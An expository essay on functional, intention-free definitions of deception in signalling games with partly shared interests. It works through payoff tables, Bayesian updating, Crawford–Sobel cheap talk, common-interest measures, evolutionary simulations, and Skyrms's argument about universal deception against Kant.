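# Functional definitions of deception in signalling games with partly shared interests

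## Signalling games and the idea of deception without intention

Under a functional definition of deception, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and benefits the sender, whether or not the sender intends anything. Biologists developed such definitions for animals, and philosophers gave them a mathematical form in small models of communication, where one player knows something about the world and another has to act on it. Researchers have since applied the definitions to AI systems, for which it is often just as hard to say whether a misleading output is intentional. Competing definitions classify even some surprisingly small examples differently. Manolo Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that they also apply the label "deception" to communication that serves both sides fairly.

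### From intention to benefit

Philosophers have traditionally defined deceiving someone as intentionally causing her to have a false belief. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis argue that this definition is too narrow, even for people. A large bet in poker may raise enough doubt to make your opponent fold without convincing him that you hold strong cards. His estimate of the odds becomes less accurate, but he need not acquire a false belief. The definition also excludes senders that have no intentions about anyone's beliefs, such as insects. Some fireflies and butterflies mislead their predators or prey because evolution shaped their signals and appearance that way.

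Receivers often make mistakes without being deceived. Requiring that the sender intend to mislead separates these mistakes from deception, so a definition that drops intention needs another way to do it. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma: an account that appeals to intentions excludes the firefly, and an account without them cannot distinguish deception from error. They note that most people who study human deception keep intention and give up on a theory that would also cover animals.

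Biologists instead define deception by the sender's interests. On the standard biological accounts, deception requires a signal that carries false information, a sender who benefits from it, and a receiver who acts less well than he might have. Fallis and Lewis explain why benefit can replace intention in the definition. If misleading the receiver benefits the sender, natural selection reinforces the misleading signal, so the receiver's error is not merely bad luck. Artiga and Paternotte cite the example of subordinate tufted capuchin monkeys, which give predator alarms when there is no predator and get more food while the dominant animals are distracted. It is hard to establish whether a capuchin intends anything by the call, but a biologist can investigate whether false alarms benefit the caller without settling that question.

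Fallis and Lewis count a signal as benefiting the sender if it harms her but helps enough of her relatives to benefit her genes. Writers disagree about whether deception also requires the receiver to lose. Fallis and Lewis see no reason to exclude white lies told to spare someone embarrassment, because the receiver's loss does nothing to explain why anyone sends the signal. Artiga and Paternotte go further and drop both the sender's benefit and the receiver's loss from the definition.

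Functional definitions of deception remain imprecise until they specify what makes a signal misleading and what baseline the sender's gain is measured against. To specify both, philosophers turned to the signalling game, a model from the theory of meaning.

### The sender-receiver game

David Lewis (not the Peter Lewis above) introduced the sender-receiver game in his 1969 book *Convention*. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (2012), Lewis meant it to answer W. V. Quine's scepticism about meaning by showing that two rational agents could maintain a system of signs with at least a rudimentary meaning.

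In each round of the game, chance determines the state of the world, and the sender observes it and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff. In the games relevant here, the signal affects the payoffs only through the act it leads to, which game theorists call cheap talk. Lewis concentrated on players with fully shared interests. In his games, each state has one right act, and both players benefit when the receiver chooses it.

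A strategy is a complete set of instructions for one player. The sender's strategy assigns a signal to each state, or a set of probabilities over signals if she randomizes. The receiver's strategy likewise assigns acts to signals. Together, the two strategies determine a mapping from states to acts. Given the probabilities of the states, this mapping determines each player's average payoff.

A player's strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give that player a higher payoff, given what the other player does. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. In the simplest interesting case, there are two states, two signals, two acts and fully shared interests. The sender might use signal A for state 1 and signal B for state 2, or the reverse, with the receiver acting accordingly. Both arrangements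 always lead to the right act, and nothing in the game favours either, so the meaning of the signals is a matter of convention. There are also equilibria in which the signals carry no information. For example, the sender may send the same signal in both states, which is called pooling, while the receiver ignores all signals. The sender cannot gain by changing a signal that the receiver ignores, and the receiver cannot gain by attending to a signal that is the same in both states.

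Lewis assumed rational players who know what game they are in. Skyrms (2008), in a draft of *Signals* (published in 2010), kept Lewis's game but dropped the assumption of rationality. In the replicator dynamics, his simplest model of evolution, a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. In symbols, dp(A)/dt = p(A)[U(A) − U], where p(A) is the share of strategy A, U(A) is its average payoff and U is the average payoff in the population.

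That is enough for signalling to emerge. In the smallest game, with equally likely states, almost every starting population ends up in one of the two perfect systems. Evolution does not settle on the pooling equilibria because they are unstable, as Skyrms notes in a later chapter of *Signals*. Signalling can also emerge through learning. Skyrms reports a proof that two players who increasingly repeat whatever was rewarded before will reach perfect signalling with probability one. The payoffs in these models need not involve any feeling. The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* explains that *rewarded* behaviour is just behaviour that happens more often as a result. The game therefore applies to bacteria as well as it does to people, as a theory of deception without intention requires.

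### How a signal comes to carry information

If signals have no built-in meaning, whatever information they carry must come from the pattern in which the sender uses them. Suppose there are two equally likely states. In state 1 the sender always sends signal A. In state 2 she sends A half the time and B the other half. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of state 1 once A has arrived:

P(state 1 | A) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

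Signal A raises the probability of state 1 from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the probability of state 2 from 1/2 to 1/3. Signal B, which the sender sends only in state 2, makes state 2 certain. The calculation doesn't use the receiver's strategy or beliefs. These are the probabilities from where the receiver stands, as Fallis and Lewis put it, even if the receiver is too simple an organism to have beliefs about them.

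A signal can mislead only as part of a whole strategy. If the sender had always used A in both states, A would have left the probabilities at 1/2 each and carried no information. Under the strategy in the example, A misleads when she sends it in state 2, because it makes the true state seem less likely than before.

Skyrms measures the information that a signal carries about a state by the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Signal A carries about 0.42 bits for state 1 and −0.58 for state 2, and Skyrms takes the list of these numbers to be the signal's content. Godfrey-Smith doubts that a receiver can use these numbers. A receiver choosing an act needs to know how probable each state now is (here 2/3 and 1/3), and gains nothing by also learning how far the probabilities have moved. He is clearly right about predicting what a receiver will do, since a best response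 depends on the new probabilities and the payoffs. But the size and direction of the change matter for judging whether a signal misled.

### Two games with partly shared interests

A sender whose interests fully match the receiver's has no motive to mislead, so the debate about functional deception has focused on games in which the players agree about some states or comparisons and disagree about others. Most of the discussion below uses two of these games. In both, all states are equally likely, and the tables list the sender's payoff first.

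The three-state game comes from Skyrms's book:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fallis and Lewis illustrate these payoffs with a simple imaginary species whose females signal to males before mating. A female is terrestrial (state 1), amphibious (state 2) or purely aquatic (state 3), and the male cannot tell which. He decides whether they will mate on dry land (act 1), in the water (act 2) or on the beach (act 3). Terrestrial females can mate on land or on the beach, amphibious ones on the beach or in the water, and aquatic ones only in the water. If the female is aquatic, both prefer the water. The other two types do much better on the beach, where they get 10 instead of 2. The male prefers land with a terrestrial female and water with an amphibious one, but he loses little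 by going to the beach, where he gets 8 instead of 10.

If the females send no informative signal, the male expects a payoff of 10/3 (about 3.3) from dry land, 6.7 from the water and 5.3 from the beach, so he always goes to the water. Terrestrial females then fail to mate, amphibious females get 2, and the average female payoff is 4. Both sexes could do better if some information passed between them.

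The second game, from Fallis and Lewis, has two states and three acts:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| State 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Suppose we keep the story but drop the aquatic females, which leaves two states. In state 1, the receiver's favourite act gives the sender her maximum of 12, so their interests are fairly close. In state 2, his favourite act gives her nothing. Act 3 gives her 12 in either state, and the receiver chooses it if he learns nothing, because he expects 6 from it and only 5 from each of the other acts. He keeps choosing it as long as his probability for state 1 stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The sender therefore doesn't need to communicate anything, since she gets her maximum by staying silent. In the three-state game, she would lose more than half of what she could get by staying silent.

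### The sender's best equilibrium

In the three-state game, suppose the females settle on sending signal 1 if they are terrestrial or amphibious and signal 2 if they are aquatic. This pools states 1 and 2. The three states are equally likely, so by Bayes's rule the probability of state 1 given signal 1 is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. State 2 also has probability 1/2 and state 3 has probability 0, so signal 1 moves the male's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

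After signal 1, dry land now gives him 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an expected payoff of 5. The water also has an expected payoff of 5. The beach (act 3) gives 8 for certain, so he chooses it. After signal 2, he knows that the female is aquatic, so he chooses the water (act 2) for a payoff of 10.

Neither the male nor the female can do better by changing strategy alone. The male is already playing his best response, and the female gets 10 in every state, her highest payoff in the table. Once state 3 is ruled out, the beach remains the male's best choice for any probability of state 1 between 0.2 and 0.8, so the arrangement could hold even if the two types were not perfectly indistinguishable.

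Average payoffs per round compare as follows:

| | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| No informative signal | 4 | 6.7 |
| Sender's best equilibrium | 10 | 8.7 |
| Receiver knows the state | 4.7 | 10 |

The male's payoff is between what he would get by guessing and what he would get if he knew the female's type. The female gets more than twice what she would in either of those cases by obscuring the one distinction that he would use against her.

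Skyrms regards this as deception and calls signal 1 a half-truth, because in state 1 it raises the probability of state 2, which is not the true state. But it raises the probability of the true state by the same amount, and it correctly rules out state 3. Put into words, signal 1 means "terrestrial or amphibious", which is never false when a female sends it. Godfrey-Smith objects that "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." We can't decide whether she is deceiving the receiver by asking what she intended, because the model contains no intentions. It contains a sender who benefits from what she leaves out and a receiver who would have acted differently had he known it.

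## How partly shared interests shape what gets communicated

Deception can last only where interests partly overlap. In the three-state game, the female benefits from being vague only because the male does better by listening to her than by guessing. If their payoffs were identical, she would have no motive to hide the state, and if she gained exactly what he lost, he would have no reason to listen.

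When the players' interests are fully opposed, signals are worth nothing to the receiver in equilibrium. In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to the same total (zero in a zero-sum game), so one player's gain is the other's loss. The receiver can always ignore the signals and act on the prior probabilities, which gives him his silence baseline. No equilibrium can give him less, because he would switch to ignoring the signals. No equilibrium can give him more either, because the sender could then do better by sending the same signal in every state. However he responded to a signal that never varied, he couldn't average more than his silence baseline, and she would gain whatever he lost.

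### A sender who always wants a little more

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the classic economic analysis of partly shared interests, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a better-informed sender can convey to a receiver whose preferences differ from hers. In the standard worked example, the state is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver's act is a number a. The receiver loses (a − θ)², so he wants his act to match the state. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so she wants an act that exceeds the state by a fixed amount b, her bias. For example, the sender might be a department head who knows how much money her project needs but would like slightly more, and the receiver a finance director who wants to fund exactly what it needs.

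Suppose the bias is 0.05. Exact reports can't be an equilibrium, because if the receiver believed them, a sender who observed 0.40 would report 0.45 and get the act she wants. If he learned to subtract 0.05 from every report, she would add 0.10, and so on.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has a simple form. The sender divides the range of states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the state is in. The receiver then does best by choosing the midpoint of that interval. A sender whose state lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise senders just to one side of the boundary would switch. Her ideal act, the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundary is t, the one below it is s and the one above it is u, this gives

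t + b = ½ [ (s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2 ]

which simplifies to (u − t) − (t − s) = 4b. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 in this example.

Each interval must be 0.2 longer than the one before it, which limits how many can fit. Three intervals of lengths L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4 add up to 1 if L is 2/15, so the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15, and the receiver's acts are 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15. With four intervals, the increments alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, more than the whole range. In general, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Once b reaches 1/4, even two intervals don't fit and the sender can convey nothing.

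The sender stays honest because the messages are too coarse for her to exaggerate slightly. Suppose she observes 0.45, near the top of the middle interval, and would like the act 0.50, which is 0.05 higher. The middle message leads to the act 0.30, which is 0.20 too low for her. Claiming to be in the top interval would lead to about 0.73, which is 0.23 too high, so she sends the middle message.

The sender's messages are vague but not false. The top message means "between 7/15 and 1" because she sends it in exactly those states, and the receiver interprets it that way. His act usually doesn't match the state, but given the message, it is neither too high nor too low on average.

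For b = 0.05, the average losses are as follows:

| | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| One message (pooling) | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Two messages | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Three messages | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Receiver knows the state | 0 | 0.0025 |

Both players do better with each additional message. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both always prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they compare equilibria before the sender observes the state. The last row of the table shows that the sender would also do better, on average, if the receiver knew the state. Her vagueness leaves her worse off, and she is vague only because he couldn't trust her to be precise. In the three-state game, by contrast, the females gain by pooling two states. Vagueness alone therefore doesn't show that the sender is taking advantage of the receiver. She may be withholding information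 because she can't commit to the truth, which leaves both players worse off.

### How people play the game

Economists have tested this theory in laboratories by paying people to play the sender and the receiver. In an early experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission* (1995), Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji varied how far the two players' preferences diverged. Senders disclosed more when preferences were close, as the theory predicts.

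In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) ran a version with five possible states and compared their subjects' behaviour with the most informative equilibrium. They report that average payoffs for both senders and receivers were very close to the equilibrium prediction, but messages were consistently more informative about the true state than predicted, and receivers relied on them more than they should have. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication.

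Later experiments also found overcommunication. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had Taiwanese subjects play a five-state game from an earlier experiment and a simplified version with three states. The subjects overcommunicated, but they came closer to equilibrium in the three-state version. This suggests that some of the excess honesty comes from the difficulty of working out the game, although changing the number of states could also affect behaviour in other ways.

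One common explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes her. A slightly more sophisticated sender exaggerates to exploit that belief, and a slightly more sophisticated receiver discounts for the exaggeration. If everyone kept reasoning this way, the truthful starting point would no longer matter. Because people stop early, their messages still carry some of the information a truthful message would. Hsieh and Wang were able to sort their subjects into these types.

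The evidence reviewed in *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (2025) supports only part of the theory. Over some 25 years of experiments, researchers have repeatedly confirmed that people transmit less information as their preferences diverge. But they have found little or no sign that senders divide the states into intervals. Senders tend instead to add something to the true number.

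Definitions of deception that start from false messages face a problem, because a false message can give the receiver more information than a true one. A sender who reports 7 when the state is 5 has said something false, whereas a sender in Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium never does. But if senders reliably add 2, a receiver who knows this can subtract 2 and recover the state exactly, which no receiver in the equilibrium can do. The false message misleads the receiver only to the extent that he fails to correct for it. Functional definitions avoid this problem because they depend on how a signal changes the receiver's probabilities, given how senders use it, and not on its literal meaning.

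### Measuring common interest in any game

Crawford and Sobel could express the conflict between the players as a single number, b, because their states and acts lie along a line. The acts in the mating example (land, water and beach) have no such order, so Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, devised a measure that works for any payoff table.

The measure C compares how the sender and receiver rank the acts. In each state, the players disagree on a pair of acts if the sender prefers one and the receiver prefers the other. C is based on the number of disagreements, averaged over the states using their probabilities as weights, and is scaled so that it equals 1 if the rankings always match and 0 if they are always opposite. Three acts form three pairs, so in that case C = 1 − (average number of disagreements)/3.

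In the three-state game, the players disagree in state 1 about whether land or the beach is better, and in state 2 about whether water or the beach is better. They agree about every pair in state 3. This averages 2/3 of a disagreement per state, so C = 7/9, or about 0.78. In the two-state game, they disagree about two pairs in state 2 and none in state 1 (counting the sender's tie there as no disagreement), so C = 2/3. The players therefore agree about most comparisons in both of the standard examples of deception.

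C depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it treats a difference of 1 the same as a difference of 90. This makes it easy to apply to animals, for which a biologist may know only which outcome is better. But it also ignores how much is at stake. Martínez later included this by using the payoffs themselves to calculate how much information the players need to exchange.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez tested how well C predicts communication by generating random games with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts. They drew each game's 18 payoffs at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 99. C has ten possible values in such games, and they collected 1,500 games for each value. They then used a computer program to search every game for equilibria in which the receiver's acts vary with the state. They measured this dependence by mutual information, the average number of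 bits of information that the act provides about the state. It is 0 if the acts are unrelated to the states and about 1.58 if each state has its own act.

The share of games with at least one informative equilibrium was small at low values of C, the degree of common interest, and rose with every step in C. At C = 1 it was still below 100 percent, because in about one game in nine the same act is best in every state, so the players have nothing to communicate about. The search method can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be somewhat higher at every level of C. The games also used arbitrary payoff tables, which may not resemble the situations that animals or people face.

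A high degree of common interest (C) doesn't guarantee that much information is conveyed. Some games with high C had informative equilibria that conveyed as little as 0.03 bits. It also matters how much each player's best act depends on the state. A receiver whose best act hardly changes has little need for the sender's signals. When the sender wants nearly the same act in every state, informative equilibria are most common at intermediate levels of C, where she can compromise with a receiver who wants to vary his acts.

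### When the players rank every act in opposite order

The surprising result of the 2013 search is that a few games with C = 0 have informative equilibria. In these games, the sender's best act is the receiver's worst in every state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed this example, using the games that the computer found as a guide (the sender's payoff is again first):

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
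|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1, 8 | 3, 7 | 8, 1 |
| State 2 | 8, 1 | 6, 3 | 1, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 6 | 1, 5 | 5, 3 |

The game in the table has an informative equilibrium. The sender uses signal A in state 1 and signal B in state 3. In state 2 she sends A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7. The receiver responds to A with act 2. He responds to B by choosing act 1 with probability 5/7 and act 3 with probability 2/7.

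After signal A, state 1 has a probability of 7/11 and state 2 has a probability of 4/11. If the receiver knew the state was 1, he would choose act 1 and get 8. But act 1 gives him only 1 in state 2, so it averages 60/11, slightly less than the 61/11 he gets from act 2. His uncertainty about the state therefore keeps him from using the signal against the sender. After signal B, acts 1 and 3 each give him an average of 4.5 and act 2 gives him 4.4, so he is willing to randomize between acts 1 and 3. The sender also cannot gain by changing her signals. She gets 3 from either signal in state 1 and 6 from either in state 2, and she does better with B in state 3. The acts carry about 0.67 bits of information about the state.

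This is consistent with the argument that players with opposed interests can't communicate, because that argument applies only to constant-sum games, and opposite rankings don't make a game constant-sum. In state 3 of this example, the payoffs add up to 6 under acts 1 and 2 but to 8 under act 3. Both players can gain if the signals make outcomes with higher totals more frequent. In this equilibrium, the receiver averages 5.05 and the sender 3.48, compared with 5 and at most 3.33 if the receiver ignores the signals. Every constant-sum game has C = 0, but many games with C = 0 leave a little room for mutual benefit that a measure based on rankings doesn't capture. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that informative equilibria exist in constant-sum games.

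The gains here are tiny, and the equilibrium is fragile because the sender does equally well with either signal in state 1, so nothing stops her from drifting away from the strategy that sustains it. Such games are also rare. The two philosophers found only 24 games with C = 0 and an informative equilibrium across the random samples for this study and its successor.

### Populations that never settle

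Players may not reach an informative equilibrium even when one exists, because every game in the sample also has equilibria in which no information passes. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, therefore simulated how strategies evolve. They generated 1,500 new random games for each of ten levels of C. For each game, they ran the replicator dynamics on a population of senders and a population of receivers from 1,000 random starting points, making 15 million simulations in total. They checked whether the acts still carried information about the states after 1,000 units of time.

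The evolutionary results correlated at 0.999 with those of the search for equilibria. Communication rarely evolved at C = 0 and was by far the most common outcome at C = 1. The only games with C = 1 in which it never evolved were the 165 (out of 1,500) in which one act was best in every state. For most levels of common interest, then, counting equilibria gives a good indication of what will evolve.

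At C = 0, something else happened. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith report that communication persisted in about ten thousand runs out of half a million, or 2 percent, though the design they describe implies 1.5 million runs at each level. None of these runs was approaching an equilibrium. In most of them, the two populations chased each other in a cycle. Part of the payoff table for one such game shows how:

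| | Act 1 | Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 2 | 0, 95 | 99, 1 |
| State 3 | 57, 26 | 15, 62 |

Most senders use signal 1 in state 3, and some also use it in state 2. When few of them use it in state 2, signal 1 is good evidence of state 3, and receivers who answer it with act 2 do well and multiply. A sender in state 2 can then get 99 by sending signal 1, so more senders do so. Receivers who answer with act 2 now get 1 whenever the state is 2, and those who answer with act 1 begin to spread. Senders who use signal 1 in state 2 then get nothing, so they go back to their other signal and the cycle starts again. Throughout the cycle, the acts carry between 0.67 and 0.69 bits of information about the state. Senders never use signal 1 in state 1, so receivers who see it can always rule that state out.

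While signal 1 is spreading to state 2, its use there fits the basic functional idea of deception well. It leads receivers to act as if the state were 3, and it spreads because this error benefits the senders. Receivers have no lasting reason to tolerate the error, so they change how they respond. The senders then lose their advantage, although signalling continues.

Elliott Wagner had already found something similar in *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012), as Martínez and Godfrey-Smith note. Wagner used the stricter standard of conflict, a constant-sum game. The players' strategies changed chaotically and never settled down, but the players still exchanged information. The constant-sum argument doesn't exclude this, because it applies only when each player is playing a best response to the other, and populations that are always adjusting never meet that condition.

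It is doubtful how much of this would hold outside the simulations. In one apparently chaotic game with C = 0, senders were perfectly informative about half of the time, but only because the model tracked strategies with extremely small shares of the population. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith treated every strategy with a share below one in ten billion as extinct, the perfect signalling disappeared. When they repeated the simulations with mutation, so that new strategies kept appearing at random, no game with C = 0 sustained communication. In the original simulations, the lowest value of C at which any population evolved towards an informative equilibrium was 0.22, where the players still disagree about more than three quarters of all comparisons.

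## Skyrms's definition: moving probabilities the wrong way for gain

In the cycling populations just described, a sender who uses a signal in an unusual state obviously misleads receivers, because she makes the true state look less likely. The females in the three-state game never do this at the sender's best equilibrium. Signal 1 makes a female's true type look more likely, yet the male who receives it goes to the beach, which he would not do if he knew her type. Brian Skyrms's definition of deception covers both cases.

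In a passage from *Signals* that Fallis and Lewis quote, Skyrms defines deception by three conditions. First, the signal carries misinformation, meaning that it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Second, the sender sends it systematically. Third, it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

### Misinformation in bits

In symbols, Skyrms's measure of the information that a signal M carries in favour of a state S is

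log₂ Pr(S | M) − log₂ Pr(S)

A signal misinforms if this number is negative for the true state or positive for any false state.

For signal 1 at the sender's best equilibrium, the number is log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/3), or about 0.58 bits, for both state 1 and state 2. For state 3, which the signal rules out, it is minus infinity. If the female is amphibious, the signal misinforms because it favours state 1 as well as state 2. As Godfrey-Smith notes, many signals carry accurate information and misinformation at once. Skyrms doesn't weigh one against the other, so any misinformation, however little, satisfies his first condition.

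The passage leaves "systematically" undefined. It can't mean "in equilibrium", because Skyrms holds that much of life happens out of equilibrium and that deception helps push a system towards it. At a minimum, the word excludes isolated slips that aren't part of the sender's strategy.

### The comparison with full disclosure

Whether a signal benefits one player at another's expense depends on what would have happened otherwise. Skyrms doesn't state this alternative in his definition, but his examples show it. In discussing the three-state game, he says that the receiver would have chosen a different act with accurate knowledge of the state. Fallis and Lewis conclude that he measures both benefit and expense against the full-disclosure baseline, which is what each player would get if the receiver knew the true state.

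Applied to the sender's best equilibrium, the definition gives these results (payoffs under full disclosure are in parentheses):

| True state | Probability of true state | False state that becomes more likely | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 | State 2, 1/3 to 1/2 | 10 (2) | 8 (10) | Yes |
| State 2 | 1/3 to 1/2 | State 1, 1/3 to 1/2 | 10 (2) | 8 (10) | Yes |
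| State 3 | 1/3 to 1 | None | 10 (10) | 10 (10) | No |

An amphibious female who sends signal 1 therefore deceives the male. Her signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial, her payoff is 10 instead of 2, and his is 8 instead of 10.

This baseline makes the receiver's expense very easy to establish. If he knew the state, he would choose the act with the highest payoff for him, so no signal can leave him better off than full disclosure would. He suffers an "expense" whenever he fails to choose the best act for the state, even if he would do much worse on average without any signals. The sender's benefit is harder to establish, because full disclosure may give her anything from her highest payoff to her lowest.

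### What the definition has in its favour

Everything in the table follows from the prior probabilities, the two strategies and the payoffs. The definition doesn't depend on what the sender intended or what the receiver believed, so it can apply even to bacteria, which Skyrms includes among signalling organisms. To apply it to them, a biologist would need to know how often cells release a molecule in each condition, how other cells respond, and how each response affects the growth of both. The payoffs under full disclosure would be the hardest to find, because they depend on what the receiving cells would do with information they may never get.

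The definition also covers a standard biological example that a narrower one would miss. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. When this mimicry is new, a flash mostly indicates a mate, so a predator who flashes lowers the probability the male should assign to her presence. But Skyrms points out that at equilibrium the flash raises the probability of both kinds of female and leaves their ratio unchanged. The predator's flash then raises the probability of her own presence, as an honest signal would, but it still counts as misinformation because it also raises the probability of a mate when there is none.

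The drawback of including such cases is that the definition does not depend on whether a signal points towards or away from the truth overall. Fallis and Lewis illustrate this with another arrangement in the three-state game. Terrestrial females send signal A with probability 7/9 and signal B with probability 2/9, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send signal C. After A, the male's probabilities are (7/9, 2/9, 0). Dry land would give him an average of 7.8, slightly less than the 8 he is sure of on the beach, so he goes to the beach. He does the same after B. Every female and every male gets the same payoff as at the sender's best equilibrium.

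When an amphibious female sends A, the probability of her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. When she sends B, the probability of her true type rises to 7/9 and both false states become less likely, so there is no misinformation and no deception. The definition therefore classifies two in nine of the signals from terrestrial and amphibious females as deceptive. If the same females pool, it classifies all of their signals as deceptive, although none makes the true state less likely. The definition doesn't depend on how much information the male gets, and he goes to the beach in both cases, so the fact that pooling gives him less information doesn't justify this result.

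### Gains that do not explain the signal

A functional definition relies on the sender's benefit to show that the receiver's error is no accident. Fallis and Lewis argue that a benefit measured against full disclosure doesn't guarantee this. Their example is the two-state game, with a sender who chooses among three signals with the following probabilities:

| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
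| State 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| State 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The receiver's best response is act 1 after A, act 2 after B and act 3 after C. A sender who uses A in state 2 lowers the probability of the true state from 1/2 to 1/3, which misleads the receiver by any standard. She gets 4 and he gets nothing, whereas if he knew the state, she would get nothing and he would get 10. But she could get 12 by sending C, which doesn't change the probabilities at all. The comparison with full disclosure explains why she would prefer A to B, but not why she doesn't always send C.

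Evolution wouldn't preserve her use of A either. In state 2 her signals earn 4.5 on average and A earns 4, so A becomes rarer in that state under the replicator dynamics. Her strategy as a whole earns 8.3 per round, compared with 6 under full disclosure and 12 if she sent the same signal in both states. Fallis and Lewis accept that a sender who had previously revealed everything would have a reason to switch to this strategy, in which case A might be deceptive. The switch would not benefit a sender who had previously revealed nothing.

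A defender of Skyrms could reply that using a signal in a way that is dying out isn't systematic. This would deal with the example, but only by making the second condition depend on whether something keeps the signal in use. That requirement, rather than the gain over full disclosure, would then separate deception from accident.

Because Skyrms's definition measures the benefit one state at a time, it can also count a sender as deceptive when she would do better on average by always revealing the state. Suppose the sender in the two-state game sends A four times out of five in state 1 and half the time in state 2, and otherwise sends B. The receiver chooses act 1 after A and act 2 after B. Sending A in state 2 is again deceptive by the definition, yet the sender averages 5.8, less than the 6 she would get by always revealing the state. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the deception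 itself still benefits her. Compared with always revealing the state, she gains an average of 2 in state 2, where she deceives, and loses 2.4 in state 1, where she sometimes sends B and gets nothing.

### Universal deception and the dispute over Kant

Skyrms used his definition to challenge Immanuel Kant's argument, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, that it would be self-defeating for everyone to lie whenever lying was to their advantage. If everyone made false promises to get loans, for example, nobody would believe such promises and nobody could profit from them. Other philosophers, including Michael Ruse and Elliott Sober, had already pointed out that universal deception involves no logical contradiction. Skyrms wanted to go further and show that it could be an equilibrium and so could survive evolution.

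The three-state game comes close. At the sender's best equilibrium, signal 1 is deceptive in both of the states in which females send it, but signal 2 reveals state 3 exactly. Skyrms therefore modified the game so that every signal rules out some states and raises the probability of others that are false. A simple game with this property (not Skyrms's own) consists of two copies of the disputed part of the three-state game. All four states are equally likely:

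| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Act 4 | Act 5 | Act 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |

The sender uses signal A in states 1 and 2 and signal B in states 3 and 4. The receiver answers A with act 3, which guarantees him 8, while acts 1 and 2 would each average 5. He answers B with act 6 for the same reason. The sender gets her maximum in every state, so neither player can gain by changing alone. In every state, her signal raises the probability of one false state from 1/4 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of 2, and the receiver gets 8 instead of 10. Every signal in this game is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition.

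The arrangement doesn't defeat itself in the way Kant described, because the receiver has no reason to stop listening. His average payoff would be at most 4 if he ignored the signals, and he gets twice that by responding to them, even though on this definition the sender deceives him every time.

Universal deception of this kind depends entirely on counting a signal as misinformation when it raises the probability of a false state. No signal can lower the probability of the true state in every state in which the sender uses it. The probabilities of those states add up to at most 1 before the signal and exactly 1 after it, so they can't all fall. In a game with only two states, raising the probability of the false state lowers that of the true one, so universal deception is impossible even by Skyrms's definition.

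Both of the main replies to Skyrms therefore focus on whether such signals mislead anyone. Godfrey-Smith denies that signal 1 is a half-truth and argues that a sender doesn't deceive anyone by saying something logically weaker than what she knows. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, similarly argues that the signals leave the receiver less well informed than he could have been but don't mislead him, so Kant wouldn't have considered them deceptive. Fallis and Lewis later compared the case to turning over one of three cups and learning that the ball isn't under it.

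Fallis did grant that Skyrms has shown universal deception to be possible in the sense used by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose influential analysis held that one person can deceive another by preventing him from becoming better informed. In their joint paper, however, Fallis and Lewis side with philosophers who call this keeping someone in the dark, and they say that a sender who does it may be sneaky without being deceptive.

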